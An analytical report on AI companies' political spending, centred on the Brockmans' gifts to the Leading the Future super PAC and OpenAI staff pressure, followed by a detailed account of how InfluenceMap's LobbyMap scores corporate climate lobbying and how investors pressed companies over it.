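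### How close was OpenAI to Leading the Future?

OpenAI's account of who paid is probably right. Federal filings list the $25 million under the Brockmans' own names. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Transformer that neither the group nor any affiliate had ever received OpenAI money, and that its leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, made all its decisions.

But OpenAI's statement omitted Lehane's part in founding the group. Lapowsky's March 2026 profile, *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, reports that Lehane, who had earlier started Fairshake, had input into creating Leading the Future. Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, contrasted OpenAI's statement with a Wall Street Journal report that Lehane took part in "initial conversations" about the need for industry-friendly policies. Transformer reported that people in AI policy circles believed he had also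 picked Vlasto to help run the group. This is hearsay, but neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied it when asked.

OpenAI said the people setting up the group had consulted Lehane but that he "has no current involvement". Lehane told Wired that he had advised Brockman on political spending only "in a very general way". Lapowsky's profile cites a report by The Information that Lehane "provides informal advice" to the super PAC, which suggests his role may have continued after the launch.

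Nathan Leamer, the executive director of Build American AI, texted Transformer on May 3 that OpenAI was one of four entities that funded his project. He later added that "the corporate funders all have a say", although they dealt with Moffatt and Vlasto directly. OpenAI replied that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

Leamer may have used "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman, which would fit the filings. The group had encouraged that confusion by claiming in its launch press release to represent "a coalition of leading AI companies and innovators", as Piper (2026) points out in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*. Outsiders cannot rule out a company gift to Build American AI, because the nonprofit does not have to name its donors. OpenAI's reply about the Brockmans is less reassuring than it sounds because, according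 to Leamer, Leading the Future funds Build American AI, so the Brockmans' money may have reached the nonprofit indirectly.

The two organizations' policy positions also leave it unclear whether OpenAI controlled them. After OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, Build American AI did too, and Leading the Future supported New York's RAISE Act. This could be a sign of OpenAI's influence. But Build American AI waited until the Illinois legislature had passed the bill, and it criticized the outside audits that OpenAI had accepted. A group taking instructions from OpenAI would be unlikely to do that. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given Leading the Future twice as much as the Brockmans had, and another group the firm backs had opposed SB 315 outright. The evidence shows that OpenAI's policy chief helped start Leading the Future, but not that OpenAI controlled it.

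### Should an executive's gift count as the company's lobbying?

Executives have the same political rights as anyone else, and California law bars employers from controlling their employees' political activities, so OpenAI probably could not have ordered Brockman to stop. The same freedom protects Cerón Uribe, who gave another $200,000 to a super PAC supporting Bores. If OpenAI were responsible for every employee's gift, it would have been on both sides of that race. Most executives' gifts also have no clear connection to AI. Sam Altman's largest gifts in 2025 were $7,000 to a fundraising committee for Senator Mark Warner and $6,600 to Virginia's Democratic Party, according to Gizmodo. Counting such gifts as AI lobbying would make a company's record less informative.

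On the other hand, a president has far more power over a company than a research engineer. In August, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (Axios, 2026) cited a source who said Brockman was becoming more involved at every level of OpenAI. The company is preparing to go public, and Rozen notes that federal requirements that slowed the release of new models could cut AI companies' profits. Bruce Freed, who runs the Center for Political Accountability, a nonprofit that promotes disclosure of corporate political spending, told Fearn that boards should consider the reputational risk when executives' giving overlaps with the company's regulatory interests.

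The Tech Oversight Project went further and called OpenAI and the super PAC "two sides of the same coin". Their disagreement over audits is hard to reconcile with that claim. Financial benefit is also too broad a test for deciding which personal gifts to count, since any employee who owns shares may gain from weaker rules. The best reason to count some personal gifts is that, if all of them were ignored, a company could publicly support a bill while its wealthiest executives paid for campaigns against the bill's sponsors, and the company's record would not reflect those campaigns.

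A workable rule would separate listing a gift from blaming the company for it. An outside group that tracks lobbying could list a gift beside the company's own record if it met three conditions:

- The donor is a director or senior executive, or is married to one. Leaving out spouses would remove half of the Brockmans' $25 million.
- The recipient works mainly on AI policy or on electing people because of it.
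- The donor gives more than a set amount in one election cycle, perhaps $100,000.

The gift would count as the company's indirect lobbying only if the company was involved. Paying for the gift would clearly qualify, and would usually be illegal. Helping to plan the gift or the recipient's campaigns would also qualify, as would giving company money to the same network. A company could reduce its responsibility by naming which of the group's positions it rejects. OpenAI's statement that no outside group speaks for it distances the company only in general terms.

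| Gift | List it? | Count it as the company's? |
|---|---|---|
| The Brockmans' $25 million to Leading the Future | Yes | Partly. Lehane advised on the group's founding, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI funded or directed it |
| The Brockmans' $25 million to MAGA Inc. | No. The group does not work mainly on AI | No |
| Dario Amodei's $1 million to Public First's super PAC network | Yes | Yes. Anthropic funds the same network |
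| Cerón Uribe's $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance | No. He is not a senior executive | No |

These criteria are stricter for Anthropic than for OpenAI, which seems right because Anthropic openly funds the network its chief executive supports. Its gift is, however, consistent with the company's public statements. The treatment of MAGA Inc. is less satisfying, because a $25 million gift to a president's super PAC might affect AI policy more than congressional ads would. But counting that gift would require guessing at the Brockmans' motives.

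OpenAI could object to the "partly" in the first row, because its June statement says employees who advise political groups also speak only for themselves. That is a good defense for an engineer who helps a campaign at weekends, but Lehane's job is to run OpenAI's political strategy, so his advice on an AI super PAC is hard to separate from his work for the company. OpenAI therefore bears some responsibility for helping to start the group, but much less for the ads it later ran.

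### Did staff pressure change Brockman's mind?

The timing suggests that the staff's objections influenced Brockman. Staff objected in May, OpenAI issued its statement on June 1, and Brockman told staff ten days later that he had no plans to give more. He cited the effect on the company and its people. Guardrails Alliance also credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it had an interest in claiming a success.

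But the second payment was already late by the end of March, at least a month before staff met Lehane. Brockman may have had doubts by then, and his May interview suggests that he disliked how the group spent some of its money. If so, he could have presented a decision he had already made as a response to his colleagues. Or he may still have intended to pay in March and was merely late. He has not explained publicly, and his representative declined to comment to the New York Times.

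Yildirim emphasizes the wider public backlash against AI and data centers. Some of it came too late to explain the June 11 message. Bores lost his primary on June 23. News of the staff gifts and OpenAI's security incident at Hugging Face came in July, and in September about a hundred Democratic campaign workers urged their party to refuse Leading the Future's money. These events may have discouraged Brockman from renewing his pledge, but they could not have caused him to drop it. Staff pressure therefore explains OpenAI's statement fairly well but only partly explains Brockman's decision.

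The withdrawal probably had little effect on the elections, because Leading the Future kept the first $25 million and had twice as much from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders.

Staff had less success in 2024, when some of them signed an open letter supporting SB 1047. Lapowsky reports that Kwon told employees they were free to sign, but OpenAI kept opposing the bill. In 2026, staff asked for something much easier for the company to grant, because OpenAI could distance itself from Leading the Future without changing its position on any law.

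Staff pressure also works only if people feel safe enough to object. In October, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" (AP, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the way OpenAI had handled their firing made former colleagues afraid to speak. Nothing public connects the firings to the dispute over Leading the Future. But because federal filings name donors and their employers, a worried employee cannot make a gift like Cerón Uribe's discreetly.

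## How climate lobbying is scored: the LobbyMap method

Two trackers of AI lobbying disagreed about whether OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and neither label was quite right. Researchers who follow climate lobbying have dealt with such cases for a decade. InfluenceMap, a London think tank founded in 2015, runs LobbyMap, a database that grades companies from A+ to F on how far their lobbying supports strong climate policy. According to InfluenceMap's *LobbyMap Data*, the database covers 1,000 companies and 330 industry associations. Investors use the grades when they press companies to change. Each grade combines many judgments about individual letters, speeches and web pages.

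### What counts as lobbying, and what evidence InfluenceMap uses

InfluenceMap takes its definition of lobbying from a 2013 UN guide. The definition includes advertising, social media posts, sponsored research, campaign funding and meetings with officials, as well as the work of hired lobbyists. A company's own emissions do not affect its score, so an airline loses no points for burning fuel, but it would lose points for asking a government to drop a fuel tax.

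Analysts must use public evidence, and they search seven kinds of source: the company's websites, its social media and other channels, its answers to CDP (an investor-backed climate survey), its submissions to governments, news reports, statements by its chief executive or chair, and its financial filings and investor calls. They also use freedom of information requests to obtain letters and meeting records. Analysts do not need the company's cooperation, which is useful because a company that lobbies against its own stated position has little reason to disclose the lobbying.

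The definition includes campaign funding, but none of the seven sources is a register of political donations, so a gift to a super PAC would normally count only if the company or a news outlet had mentioned it. The methodology lists lobbying registers and paid advertising only as sources that InfluenceMap may add. InfluenceMap's analysts already make some use of registers, though, since its *Volkswagen Group* cites several German lobbying disclosures.

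### From one letter to a company's score

Analysts sort the evidence under 13 questions. Four are general, such as whether the company accepts the need for climate regulation. Seven are about types of policy, including carbon taxes, emissions trading and renewable energy. The last two are about how openly the company reports its own lobbying and that of its associations. Thirteen questions and seven sources make a grid of 91 cells. A letter from Google to the EU about renewable energy, for example, goes in the cell where "renewable energy" meets "direct consultation with governments".

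Each piece of evidence gets a score from +2 to −2. Most of the examples below come from an earlier version of the method, InfluenceMap's *Methodology for Assessing Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2020).

| Score | Position on a government's proposal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +2 | Strongly supports it or wants it stricter | Unilever called for a binding 40% energy efficiency target in Europe |
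| +1 | Supports it in general terms | A carmaker says it supports US vehicle emission standards |
| 0 | Unclear or mixed | Germany's main industry federation called a national carbon price "conceivable and doable" if it did not harm competitiveness |
| −1 | Does not support it, or attaches conditions that would weaken it | Ford backed fuel economy standards that rose every year, but wanted them loosened |
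| −2 | Opposes it | The energy company RWE called Germany's plan to end coal power by 2038 "clearly too early" |

Ford's score shows why the scale has five points. On a yes-or-no scale, Ford would have counted as supporting the standards it was trying to loosen.

An analyst also rates each item's importance from 0 to 10, so a detailed letter to a regulator counts for more than a passing remark. Suppose a cell holds a supportive web page (+2, importance 2) and a hostile letter (−1, importance 8), both from the same month. If importance works as a simple weight, the cell's score is (2 × 2 − 1 × 8) ÷ 10, or −0.4.

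Newer evidence counts for more. According to InfluenceMap (2024), items from the last one or two years carry most of the weight, items more than three years old carry little, and items more than five years old carry none. This lets a company's score recover after it changes its position. It also means that if a company kills a bill and then stays quiet for more than five years, that lobbying no longer affects its score.

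InfluenceMap then weights each cell by its source and its question. Submissions to governments and statements by top management count most among the sources, and questions about particular policies count more than general ones. The weights also vary by industry, so emission standards count for more in a carmaker's score. If a cell is empty, InfluenceMap spreads its weight over the other cells for the same question, so a company's silence on a policy does not lower its score.

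The weighted average of the cells becomes the organization score, which runs from 0 for full opposition to 100 for full support. An average of −2 corresponds to 0 and an average of +2 to 100, so the conversion is:

Organization score = 25 × (average + 2)

### How Alphabet got a B−

As of October 2025, InfluenceMap's *Alphabet* gave Google's parent company an organization score of 80. The profile shows rounded scores for 37 of the 91 cells, which add up to 43. Their average is 1.16, which converts to 79 if every cell has the same weight. Rounding and the real weights account for the remaining point.

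Alphabet did well on policy, scoring +2 in all three filled cells on emission rules, for example. It lost the most points on openness, with −2 on both disclosure questions for its answers to CDP, which apparently left out associations that oppose climate policy. Without the four disclosure cells, the same calculation gives 85. The organization score therefore combines a company's policy positions with how openly it reports them, and readers need the grid to separate the two.

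The associations count toward a company's assessment through a relationship score. Analysts score each association as they would a company. They then rate the strength of the company's tie to it from 1 to 10, and the association's political influence on a similar scale. In an association with 2,000 members, an ordinary member's tie might rate a 3 and an executive committee member's an 8. The tie's rating falls if the company publicly disagrees with the association.

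The relationship score is an average of the associations' scores, weighted by tie strength times influence. An older page by InfluenceMap has an invented company with six associations:

| Association | Its score | Strength of tie | Influence | Weight (strength × influence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 4 | 9 | 36 |
| 2 | 10% | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 40% | 9 | 8 | 72 |
| 4 | 90% | 5 | 9 | 45 |
| 5 | 40% | 4 | 5 | 20 |
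| 6 | 50% | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The weights add up to 213 and the weighted scores add up to 103.3, so the relationship score is 48%. If the company gave up its leading role in association 3, cutting that tie from 9 to 3, the score would rise to 51%. But the score would rise to 53% if the company kept the role and joined a seventh association that supports climate policy, assuming the new group scored 90%, with a 5 for both tie and influence. This is a weakness in the method, because the hostile association would still have the company's money and its executive's time.

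Alphabet's relationship score was 61. The company belongs to BusinessEurope and the US Chamber of Commerce, both of which InfluenceMap rates as working against climate policy. A Google executive also sits on the board of CalChamber, the association that led the coalition against SB 1047.

The same older page by InfluenceMap gives the formula that combines the two scores:

Overall score = organization score × (1 − W) + relationship score × W

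W is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how many associations a company belongs to, how strong its ties to them are and how influential they are. Alphabet's profile does not include W, but its B− grade means W must be between about 0.26 and 0.53, because the overall score is 80(1 − W) + 61W and a B− covers scores from 70 to 75. For example, a W of 0.4 gives a score of 72.4.

Alphabet's own lobbying would have put it on the line between B and B+, but its associations lowered its grade by one or two steps. InfluenceMap treats an overall score above 75 as broad support for climate policy and a score from 50 to 75 as mixed, so the associations moved Alphabet from broad support to mixed.

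### What the measure of intensity adds

InfluenceMap measures how hard a company lobbies with a score from 0 to 100, separate from its grade. The score adds up all the evidence of lobbying, whether it supports or opposes climate policy. A company that scores above 12 counts as active, and one above 25 as highly active. A company below 5 gets no organization score, because there is too little evidence to average.

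The figures for the other two companies in this table come from InfluenceMap's *Microsoft* and InfluenceMap's *Shell*.

| Company | Organization score | Relationship score | Grade | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 80 | 61 | B− | 24 |
| Microsoft | 79 | 64 | B− | 30 |
| Volkswagen | 65 | 56 | C | 49 |
| Shell | 60 | 54 | C− | 54 |

Shell's intensity is more than twice Alphabet's. A legislator working on a climate bill should probably worry more about a C− company that comments on everything than about an F company that rarely comments. InfluenceMap charts the grade along the bottom and intensity up the side, so the most active opponents appear in the top left corner.

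Intensity covers only lobbying that outsiders can see, and it does not measure how much a company spends or whether its lobbying succeeds. InfluenceMap describes a company that scores below 5 as insufficiently transparent, but a company may also score that low because it has no interest in climate policy.

### Is the benchmark neutral?

InfluenceMap says it takes no position of its own on policy and instead uses two outside authorities as benchmarks. If a company comments on a specific proposal from a government body charged with carrying out the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, analysts compare the comment with the proposal. They compare most other evidence, such as a speech about the future of gas, with the findings of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body.

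This arrangement keeps some of the analysts' opinions out of the scores. For example, an analyst who prefers carbon taxes to emissions trading cannot mark a company down for supporting a government's trading scheme. The profiles also link each score to a quotation and a source, so a reader who suspects bias can check the evidence.

But analysts have to choose which government's position to use as the benchmark. In 2020 InfluenceMap did not accept the US federal government as an authority because it had rejected the Paris Agreement, so analysts scored comments on US vehicle standards against the Environmental Protection Agency's earlier, stricter rules, which California's regulator still supported. Analysts also set aside a government's proposal if it clearly conflicts with the IPCC's findings or if companies have already had a significant influence on it.

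Without the last exception, a company could persuade a government to weaken a rule and then earn points for supporting the weaker version. But applying the exception means judging why a government changed its mind, which outsiders often cannot know, as the dispute over the EU's 2026 changes to the AI Act showed. For example, in 2025 Volkswagen supported a European Commission proposal to give carmakers until 2027 to meet a 2025 emissions target. The Commission is normally one of the authorities, but InfluenceMap describes the proposal as weakening the target and lists Volkswagen's support among its efforts to gain flexibility.

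Turning science into scores takes judgment too. The IPCC found that coal's share of electricity falls to between 0 and 2% by 2050 in most scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. InfluenceMap used such findings to derive a rule that any call for new coal plants scores negatively, even if the plants would capture their carbon. It argued that coal plants last for decades and that carbon capture may not spread fast enough. This inference is sensible, but the IPCC did not make it a rule for companies, and says its assessments are not "policy-prescriptive". Preferring the scenarios with the deepest cuts is also a choice, since the Paris Agreement's firm commitment is to keep warming well below 2°C.

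The scale also gives higher scores for supporting stricter policy. A company can earn +2 by asking for more than the government proposed, however costly that would be, while one that wants a different way to reach the same goal may lose points. In 2023 Microsoft told the EU that it favored EU-wide targets for each industry over binding national targets. InfluenceMap judged that this would limit the regulation. That may be true, but a company could also prefer EU-wide targets because it thinks they would cut emissions more cheaply.

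So the claim to take no view is too strong. InfluenceMap says its mission is to "drive ambitious action" by companies and governments, and the benchmarks fit that mission. People who accept the Paris goals can use the grades with few worries. Someone who thinks those goals cost too much can still learn from Alphabet's score of 80 that the company mostly asks for strict climate policy, but the score gives them no reason to praise it.

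The benchmarks have also changed. In 2020 analysts relied mainly on governments' proposals, and by 2024 they used the IPCC's findings by default. A company's score could therefore move between those years without any change in its lobbying.

### Would two analysts give the same score?

InfluenceMap says its system is designed to produce "identical and replicable" results no matter who does the scoring. Analysts work from written guidelines, which helps. The usual test is to have two people score the same few hundred items separately and publish how often they agree, but the methodology includes no such figure.

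Some scores depend on fine distinctions. In InfluenceMap's examples, a company that supports a renewable energy law on condition that the government reviews it every year gets 0, while one that supports emissions trading with major exceptions gets −1. Two careful people could disagree about when an exception becomes major, how important an item is, or whether a company's tie to an association is a 5 or a 7. Influence is even more subjective, because it comes from surveying the opinions of businesspeople, officials and campaigners.

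How much this matters depends on whether the analysts disagree in a consistent direction. In Alphabet's grid, with equal weights, moving one cell by one point changes the organization score by about 0.7. If one analyst is harsher on some items and more lenient on others, the differences mostly cancel. An analyst who was one point harsher on every item would lower the score from 80 to 55. A one-point difference in overall score, like that between Alphabet and Microsoft, is therefore not meaningful, but the 20-point gap between Alphabet and Shell is probably real.

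Companies can dispute a score through a form on the website. InfluenceMap says in *Comments and Questions* that it is ready to review its information when someone reports a mistake or a misreading. It also reports more than 500 exchanges a year with over 200 companies and associations about its assessments, but the methodology does not include the number of scores that changed as a result. Publishing that number, with the reasons for the changes, would help outsiders judge both the scores and the complaints.

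A company could object that an association does not speak for it. InfluenceMap partly accepts this and gives a tie less weight when the company dissents in public. In 2024 Volkswagen resigned from the policy committee of an Australian car industry association over the association's opposition to fuel efficiency standards, but remained a member. Under the guidelines, both the resignation and the public disagreement should weaken the tie. The association would still count, which is reasonable as long as Volkswagen helps to fund it.

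### General statements and private lobbying

Shell's profile shows how well the method detects when a company's general statements support climate policy more than its positions on actual rules do. InfluenceMap recorded that Shell's own lobbying report supported requirements to use sustainable aviation fuel. It also recorded that when the UK consulted on such a requirement in 2023, Shell opposed a limit on fuels made from fats and oils and wanted crop-based ethanol to qualify.

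Averaging the cells in Shell's grid with equal weights gives 78 for the four general questions, 54 for the seven policy questions, and 62 for the whole grid, including disclosure. The published score is 60, so giving more weight to specific policies lowered Shell's result by only about two points. General support for the Paris Agreement still raises the company's score well above its record on particular rules. For a reader who cares mainly about legislation, the policy rows are a better guide than the overall score.

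Private lobbying is harder to score because weighting can't correct for missing evidence. InfluenceMap acknowledges that it misses undisclosed meetings and payments. If companies are friendlier to climate policy in public than in private, their scores are too high, probably by different amounts for different companies. Freedom of information requests can recover some of the missing evidence, but only where a government has a freedom of information law and keeps good records.

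Leippold, Sautner and Yu (2026), in *Corporate Climate Lobbying*, used different evidence and got results that consistently pointed in the same direction as the LobbyMap scores, which offers some reassurance about the scores. They examined 288,596 federal lobbying reports from US-listed companies and found that about 10% dealt with climate. They inferred which side each company took from political donations, because the reports need not state it. They classed climate lobbying as probably hostile if a company's executives or lobbyists gave mainly to Republicans, and as probably supportive if they gave mainly to Democrats.

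Lobbying reports and public statements are different kinds of evidence, so the agreement suggests that the scores capture more than good public relations. But party donations are a rough guide to what a company asked for in a particular meeting, and agreement on direction cannot establish that a company should score 60 rather than 50. Leippold and colleagues also left trade associations out of their main tests, because estimating each member's share of an association's lobbying required many more assumptions. LobbyMap's analysts make similar assumptions whenever they rate the strength of a company's tie to an association.

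## How investors pressed companies over climate lobbying, and what changed

A low LobbyMap grade matters mainly because shareholders can use it when they question a company's management; it has no direct consequences for the company. Large pension funds have a financial reason to question management. If an oil company delays climate policy, its shares may gain, but a fund that also owns insurers, farmland and coastal property could lose more from the extra warming than it earns on the oil shares. The fund would not prevent that loss by selling them.

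Hodgson and Rembert (2022), in *Leading Lobbying Practices to Drive 1.5°C Policy Action*, trace this kind of pressure back to the 1970s, when members of the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, a US group that includes many religious investors, questioned drug companies about their lobbying. In the 1990s, the members turned their attention to companies that funded the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that fought climate policy. After the Paris Agreement, investors began asking more specifically that a company's lobbying, and that of its trade associations, fit the agreement's goals.

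### Meetings first, then resolutions

Investors now do much of this work through Climate Action 100+, an initiative that started in December 2017. Its more than 600 investor members press 164 of the world's largest corporate emitters, according to its *Progress Update 2025* (2026). A few investors lead the talks with each company. Since 2022, the initiative's yearly company benchmark has included InfluenceMap's assessments of lobbying, so investors come to meetings with a list of letters and associations to ask about.

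If the talks fail, an investor can file a shareholder resolution, a proposal that all shareholders vote on at the annual meeting. In the United States most such votes are advisory, so a company may legally ignore even a majority, although its directors then risk losing votes when they stand for re-election. By March 2022, a climate lobbying proposal drafted by BNP Paribas Asset Management had won six majority votes in about two years.

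Most resolutions never reach a vote. Hodgson and Rembert count more than 20 resolutions on Paris-aligned lobbying that investors filed in the US and Canada for 2022 meetings. Only four went to a vote, and investors withdrew the others after the companies committed to make progress. The withdrawals show that boards wanted to avoid a public defeat, but they can't all be counted as successes. A company can usually promise progress without giving up much, and the count doesn't show how many companies later did what they had promised.

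### What the Global Standard asks for

By March 2022 dozens of companies had published some account of their climate lobbying, but they had no common definition of a good one. That month BNP Paribas Asset Management, the Swedish pension fund AP7 and the Church of England Pensions Board launched the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, after consulting investors, companies and others in 19 countries. The launch statement, Chronos Sustainability's *New Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying calls on companies to align* (2022), warned that investors might file resolutions against companies that fell short.

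The Reuters report on the launch overstated the support for the Standard by attributing the demand to investors managing $130 trillion (Jessop, 2022). The Church of England's *New global standard on responsible climate lobbying* makes clear that this figure is the combined assets of all members of the investor networks behind the Standard. Individual investors had only just been invited to sign.

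The Standard has 14 indicators. The table groups them by what they require of a company.

| What the company should do | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Make a commitment | Align all its climate lobbying with limiting warming to 1.5°C (1), in every subsidiary and country (2), and take steps to ensure that its associations do the same (3) |
| Oversee its lobbying | Make the board responsible for oversight (4) and a senior manager for daily practice (5), check all lobbying every year (6), and consult stakeholders (7) |
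| Publish what it does | Publish a detailed yearly review of its own and its associations' lobbying (9), its memberships (12), what it pays each group and any active role there (13), and what its lobbying achieved (14) |
| Act on disagreements | Set out how it will deal with an association that lobbies against the 1.5°C goal (8), and report the conflicts it found and what it did about them (10) |
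| Support climate policy | Join or create coalitions that lobby for the 1.5°C goal (11) |

The Standard therefore combines all three versions of the demand that critics now make of AI companies: disclosure, an end to lobbying against the goal, and active support for it. But many of the indicators concern management, and a company could put a director in charge of lobbying, hold stakeholder meetings and publish its membership fees while lobbying exactly as before, so Climate Action 100+ also uses InfluenceMap's scores for the lobbying itself.

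In a 2021 survey by the proxy adviser ISS, which Hodgson and Rembert cite, 65% of investors said a company should at least report on whether its lobbying, and that of the associations it belongs to, fits the Paris goals. Only 15% of the other respondents, who were mostly companies, agreed.

### How to tell a good review from a weak one

The yearly review is the part of the Standard that outsiders can check most easily. InfluenceMap's *Assessment of Corporate Climate Policy Engagement Disclosures* (2024) sets out seven questions for grading one:

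- Does the company repeat the review every year?
- Does it explain how it decides whether lobbying fits the 1.5°C goal?
- Does it say what it will do about a conflict, and when?
- Did it find the conflicts in its own lobbying?
- Did it act on them?
- Did it find the conflicts in its associations' lobbying?
- Did it act on those?

Each answer earns 2, 1 or 0 points, and InfluenceMap converts the total out of 14 into a percentage. By 2025, four European companies had scored above 75%, which requires at least 11 points.

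A company can earn full marks without leaving any association. It has to list its possible responses, such as criticizing the association publicly, withholding money or ending its membership, and say when it would use each one. Otherwise, a company could hold friendly talks with a hostile association for ten years and claim that it had acted.

InfluenceMap checks companies' answers about conflicts against its own database. This makes it hard for a company to leave out an embarrassing letter, but a company also loses points if it honestly disagrees with InfluenceMap about whether an association is hostile. Companies have raised a serious objection of this kind with investors, saying that an association can support the Paris goals and still oppose a particular law, for example because the law puts the cost on the wrong businesses.

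Investors reply that an association's overall lobbying record matters more than its stance on any one law. They pointed out that the US Chamber of Commerce had consistently opposed major climate measures over five years, despite its supportive statements about the Paris Agreement. A single letter opposing a law might reflect a tactical disagreement, but a long series of them shows the association's position. This reply is good when an association has commented on many laws, but weaker when it has commented on only two.

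Hodgson and Rembert also describe what annoyed investors about the reviews. Companies picked which associations to cover without explaining why they had omitted the rest, or listed bills they had supported but none they had opposed. Many gave the stock answer that they don't always agree with their associations. Of the more than 60 companies that had published a report by late 2022, only about half a dozen had paid an outsider to audit it.

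Almost every company also said it stayed in associations hostile to climate policy because they were useful on other subjects, such as tax or trade. That is often true, and a company shouldn't have to give up its only way of lobbying on tariffs because its association sent one letter about climate. Investors wanted companies to explain the trade-off and give some evidence that they had at least told the association they disagreed.

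### Two companies that reviewed their associations

Climate Action 100+ presents Unilever, the consumer goods company, as a success. Investors in the initiative raised lobbying with Unilever in 2023. In March 2024 Unilever published a review of 27 associations, carried out with an independent third party. Unilever found that 13 of them did not conflict with its climate position. A year later the number had risen to 18, and several associations had moved away from obstructive positions. Unilever also reported what it was doing about the others. In its account, the initiative does not mention Unilever leaving any association. By May 2025 Unilever had the highest score in InfluenceMap's assessment of climate lobbying.

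It is hard to say how much of this the investors achieved. Unilever had been asking its associations since 2019 to confirm that their lobbying fitted the Paris Agreement, so it would probably have done some of this anyway, and Climate Action 100+ says only that investors shaped the progress "in part". The rise from 13 to 18 also doesn't show that Unilever changed five associations, because each has other members, some of whom may have wanted the same thing.

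Shell started earlier and from a much harder position. In April 2019 it published a review of 19 associations. It decided to leave one, American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers, over differences on climate policy, and stayed in nine others where it had found some misalignment. According to Hodgson and Rembert, investors did not accept everything in Shell's assessments but liked how easy the documents were to find.

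InfluenceMap still gives Shell's lobbying only a C−. Judging whether the review improved anything would require a comparable score from before 2019, but the grade does show that a company can publish an early, well-organized review and still fall far short of the Standard. Part of the problem is Shell's own lobbying, which a review of its associations would not fix.

Leaving a trade association gets the most attention, partly because outsiders can verify it. The mining company BHP left the World Coal Association in 2018 after its first review of its memberships, but stayed in the Minerals Council of Australia, which mattered more to its business. Leaving does not obviously do more good than staying. The association loses money, but it also loses a member who might have argued for a different position, and the remaining members may be the most hostile to climate policy. Staying is defensible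 if the company argues for change from within, but outsiders can judge that only if it reports what it asked for and what happened.

### More companies report, but few do it well

Climate Action 100+'s *Net Zero Company Benchmark 2025 Results* (2025) show that 39% of the companies it follows had published a review of their climate lobbying. The figure was 69% in Europe, which implies roughly a quarter elsewhere. Hardly any company produced such a review before 2019.

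Only 2% of the companies, or about three, had a lobbying review that broadly met InfluenceMap's criteria. Another 24% had one that partly met them, and 13% had one that failed, which is about a third of the companies that published a review.

The number of companies reporting on how they dealt with conflicts with their associations may also have stopped growing. InfluenceMap's *Climate Action 100+ Target Companies and Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) reports that 69 of 165 companies (42%) did so in 2024. If the 2024 and 2025 counts measure the same thing, about five fewer companies did so in 2025, although the list of companies also changed slightly.

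InfluenceMap's *Disclosure on Corporate Climate Policy Engagement* (2025) checked what 450 companies reported about their lobbying against the lobbying recorded in its database. Nearly three quarters reported something about their own lobbying, but only 15% did so completely and accurately. Almost 90% said little or nothing useful about their industry associations. Among the Climate Action 100+ companies, 1% gave an accurate account of both.

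These results show the risk of relying on disclosures that companies write themselves. Most companies will publish something if investors ask, but most of what they publish will leave out the parts investors wanted to see. Without an independent record for comparison, a reader could easily mistake a partial account for a full one.

### Has the lobbying itself changed?

The benchmark also grades the companies' actual lobbying, including that of their associations. The remaining 1% in each year had no grade.

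| Lobbying compared with the Paris goals | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Partly in line | 66% | 72% | 74% |
| Not in line | 29% | 23% | 23% |

The group of companies with the lowest grades shrank in 2024, and InfluenceMap partly credited investor pressure. But it also found that most of the improvement came through industry associations. A company's grade rises whenever an association it belongs to becomes less hostile to climate policy, so one large association changing its position can raise the grades of dozens of members, including those that never asked for the change. The 2024 improvement could therefore have happened whether many companies pressed their associations or only a few did.

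The best evidence that companies changed their lobbying comes from Europe. InfluenceMap's *European Industry and the EU’s Climate Policy 2024–29* (2025) covers nearly 200 European companies. It found that the share lobbying at least partly in line with the Paris goals rose from 24% in 2019 to 52% in 2025, while the share lobbying against them fell from 34% to 13%. InfluenceMap's press release for the study, *Significant Jump in Large EU Companies Supporting Climate Policy Since 2019* (2025), gives 27% rather than 24% for the aligned share in 2019, but the share roughly doubled on either figure.

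Most of the rise came from the share of companies whose lobbying was fully in line, which grew from 3% to 23%. This makes it harder to explain the rise as companies just sounding slightly friendlier. InfluenceMap changed its benchmarks between 2020 and 2024, which could distort the comparison in either direction unless it rescored the 2019 evidence. But the new benchmarks alone are unlikely to explain a shift this large.

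Trade associations changed much less. The share that fully supported the Paris goals rose from 2% to 12%, and the grade for BusinessEurope, which represents European employers, rose only from E+ to D−. InfluenceMap suspects a "lowest common denominator" effect, in which an association adopts the position of the few members who object most strongly.

Industry associations may still be getting the climate policy they want. In February 2024 the chemical industry's association coordinated the Antwerp Declaration, in which 73 business leaders asked the EU to avoid prescriptive climate rules and rely more on incentives. The European Commission's Clean Industrial Deal, proposed a year later, cites that process as a source of its measures. Investors who wanted stricter climate law as well as better grades for companies would have reason to be disappointed.

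### Did investors cause it?

InfluenceMap links the European shift to the Green Deal, the package of climate laws that the EU passed between 2019 and 2024, and to long investment cycles. It does not credit investors with the change. A power company that has spent billions on wind farms would want rules that reward them even if no shareholder raised the subject.

Comparing regions doesn't settle the question either. European companies publish more reviews and report more accurately than American ones, and European investors have pressed them hard. But the EU also included lobbying disclosure in its Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which requires large companies to report on environmental and social matters. InfluenceMap thinks investors and the directive both contributed. North American companies faced the same Standard and more than 20 resolutions in 2022 alone, but improved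 less. This suggests investor pressure works better where law and politics support it, though the pressure may just have been weaker in North America.

The evidence that investors caused change is stronger for disclosure than for lobbying. Companies began to publish reviews after investors asked for them, in the form investors requested, and often in exchange for investors withdrawing a resolution. It is hard to think of another reason an oil company would publish a list of its disagreements with its own trade associations. Changes in lobbying have many other possible causes, including new laws, cheaper solar panels and the price of gas.

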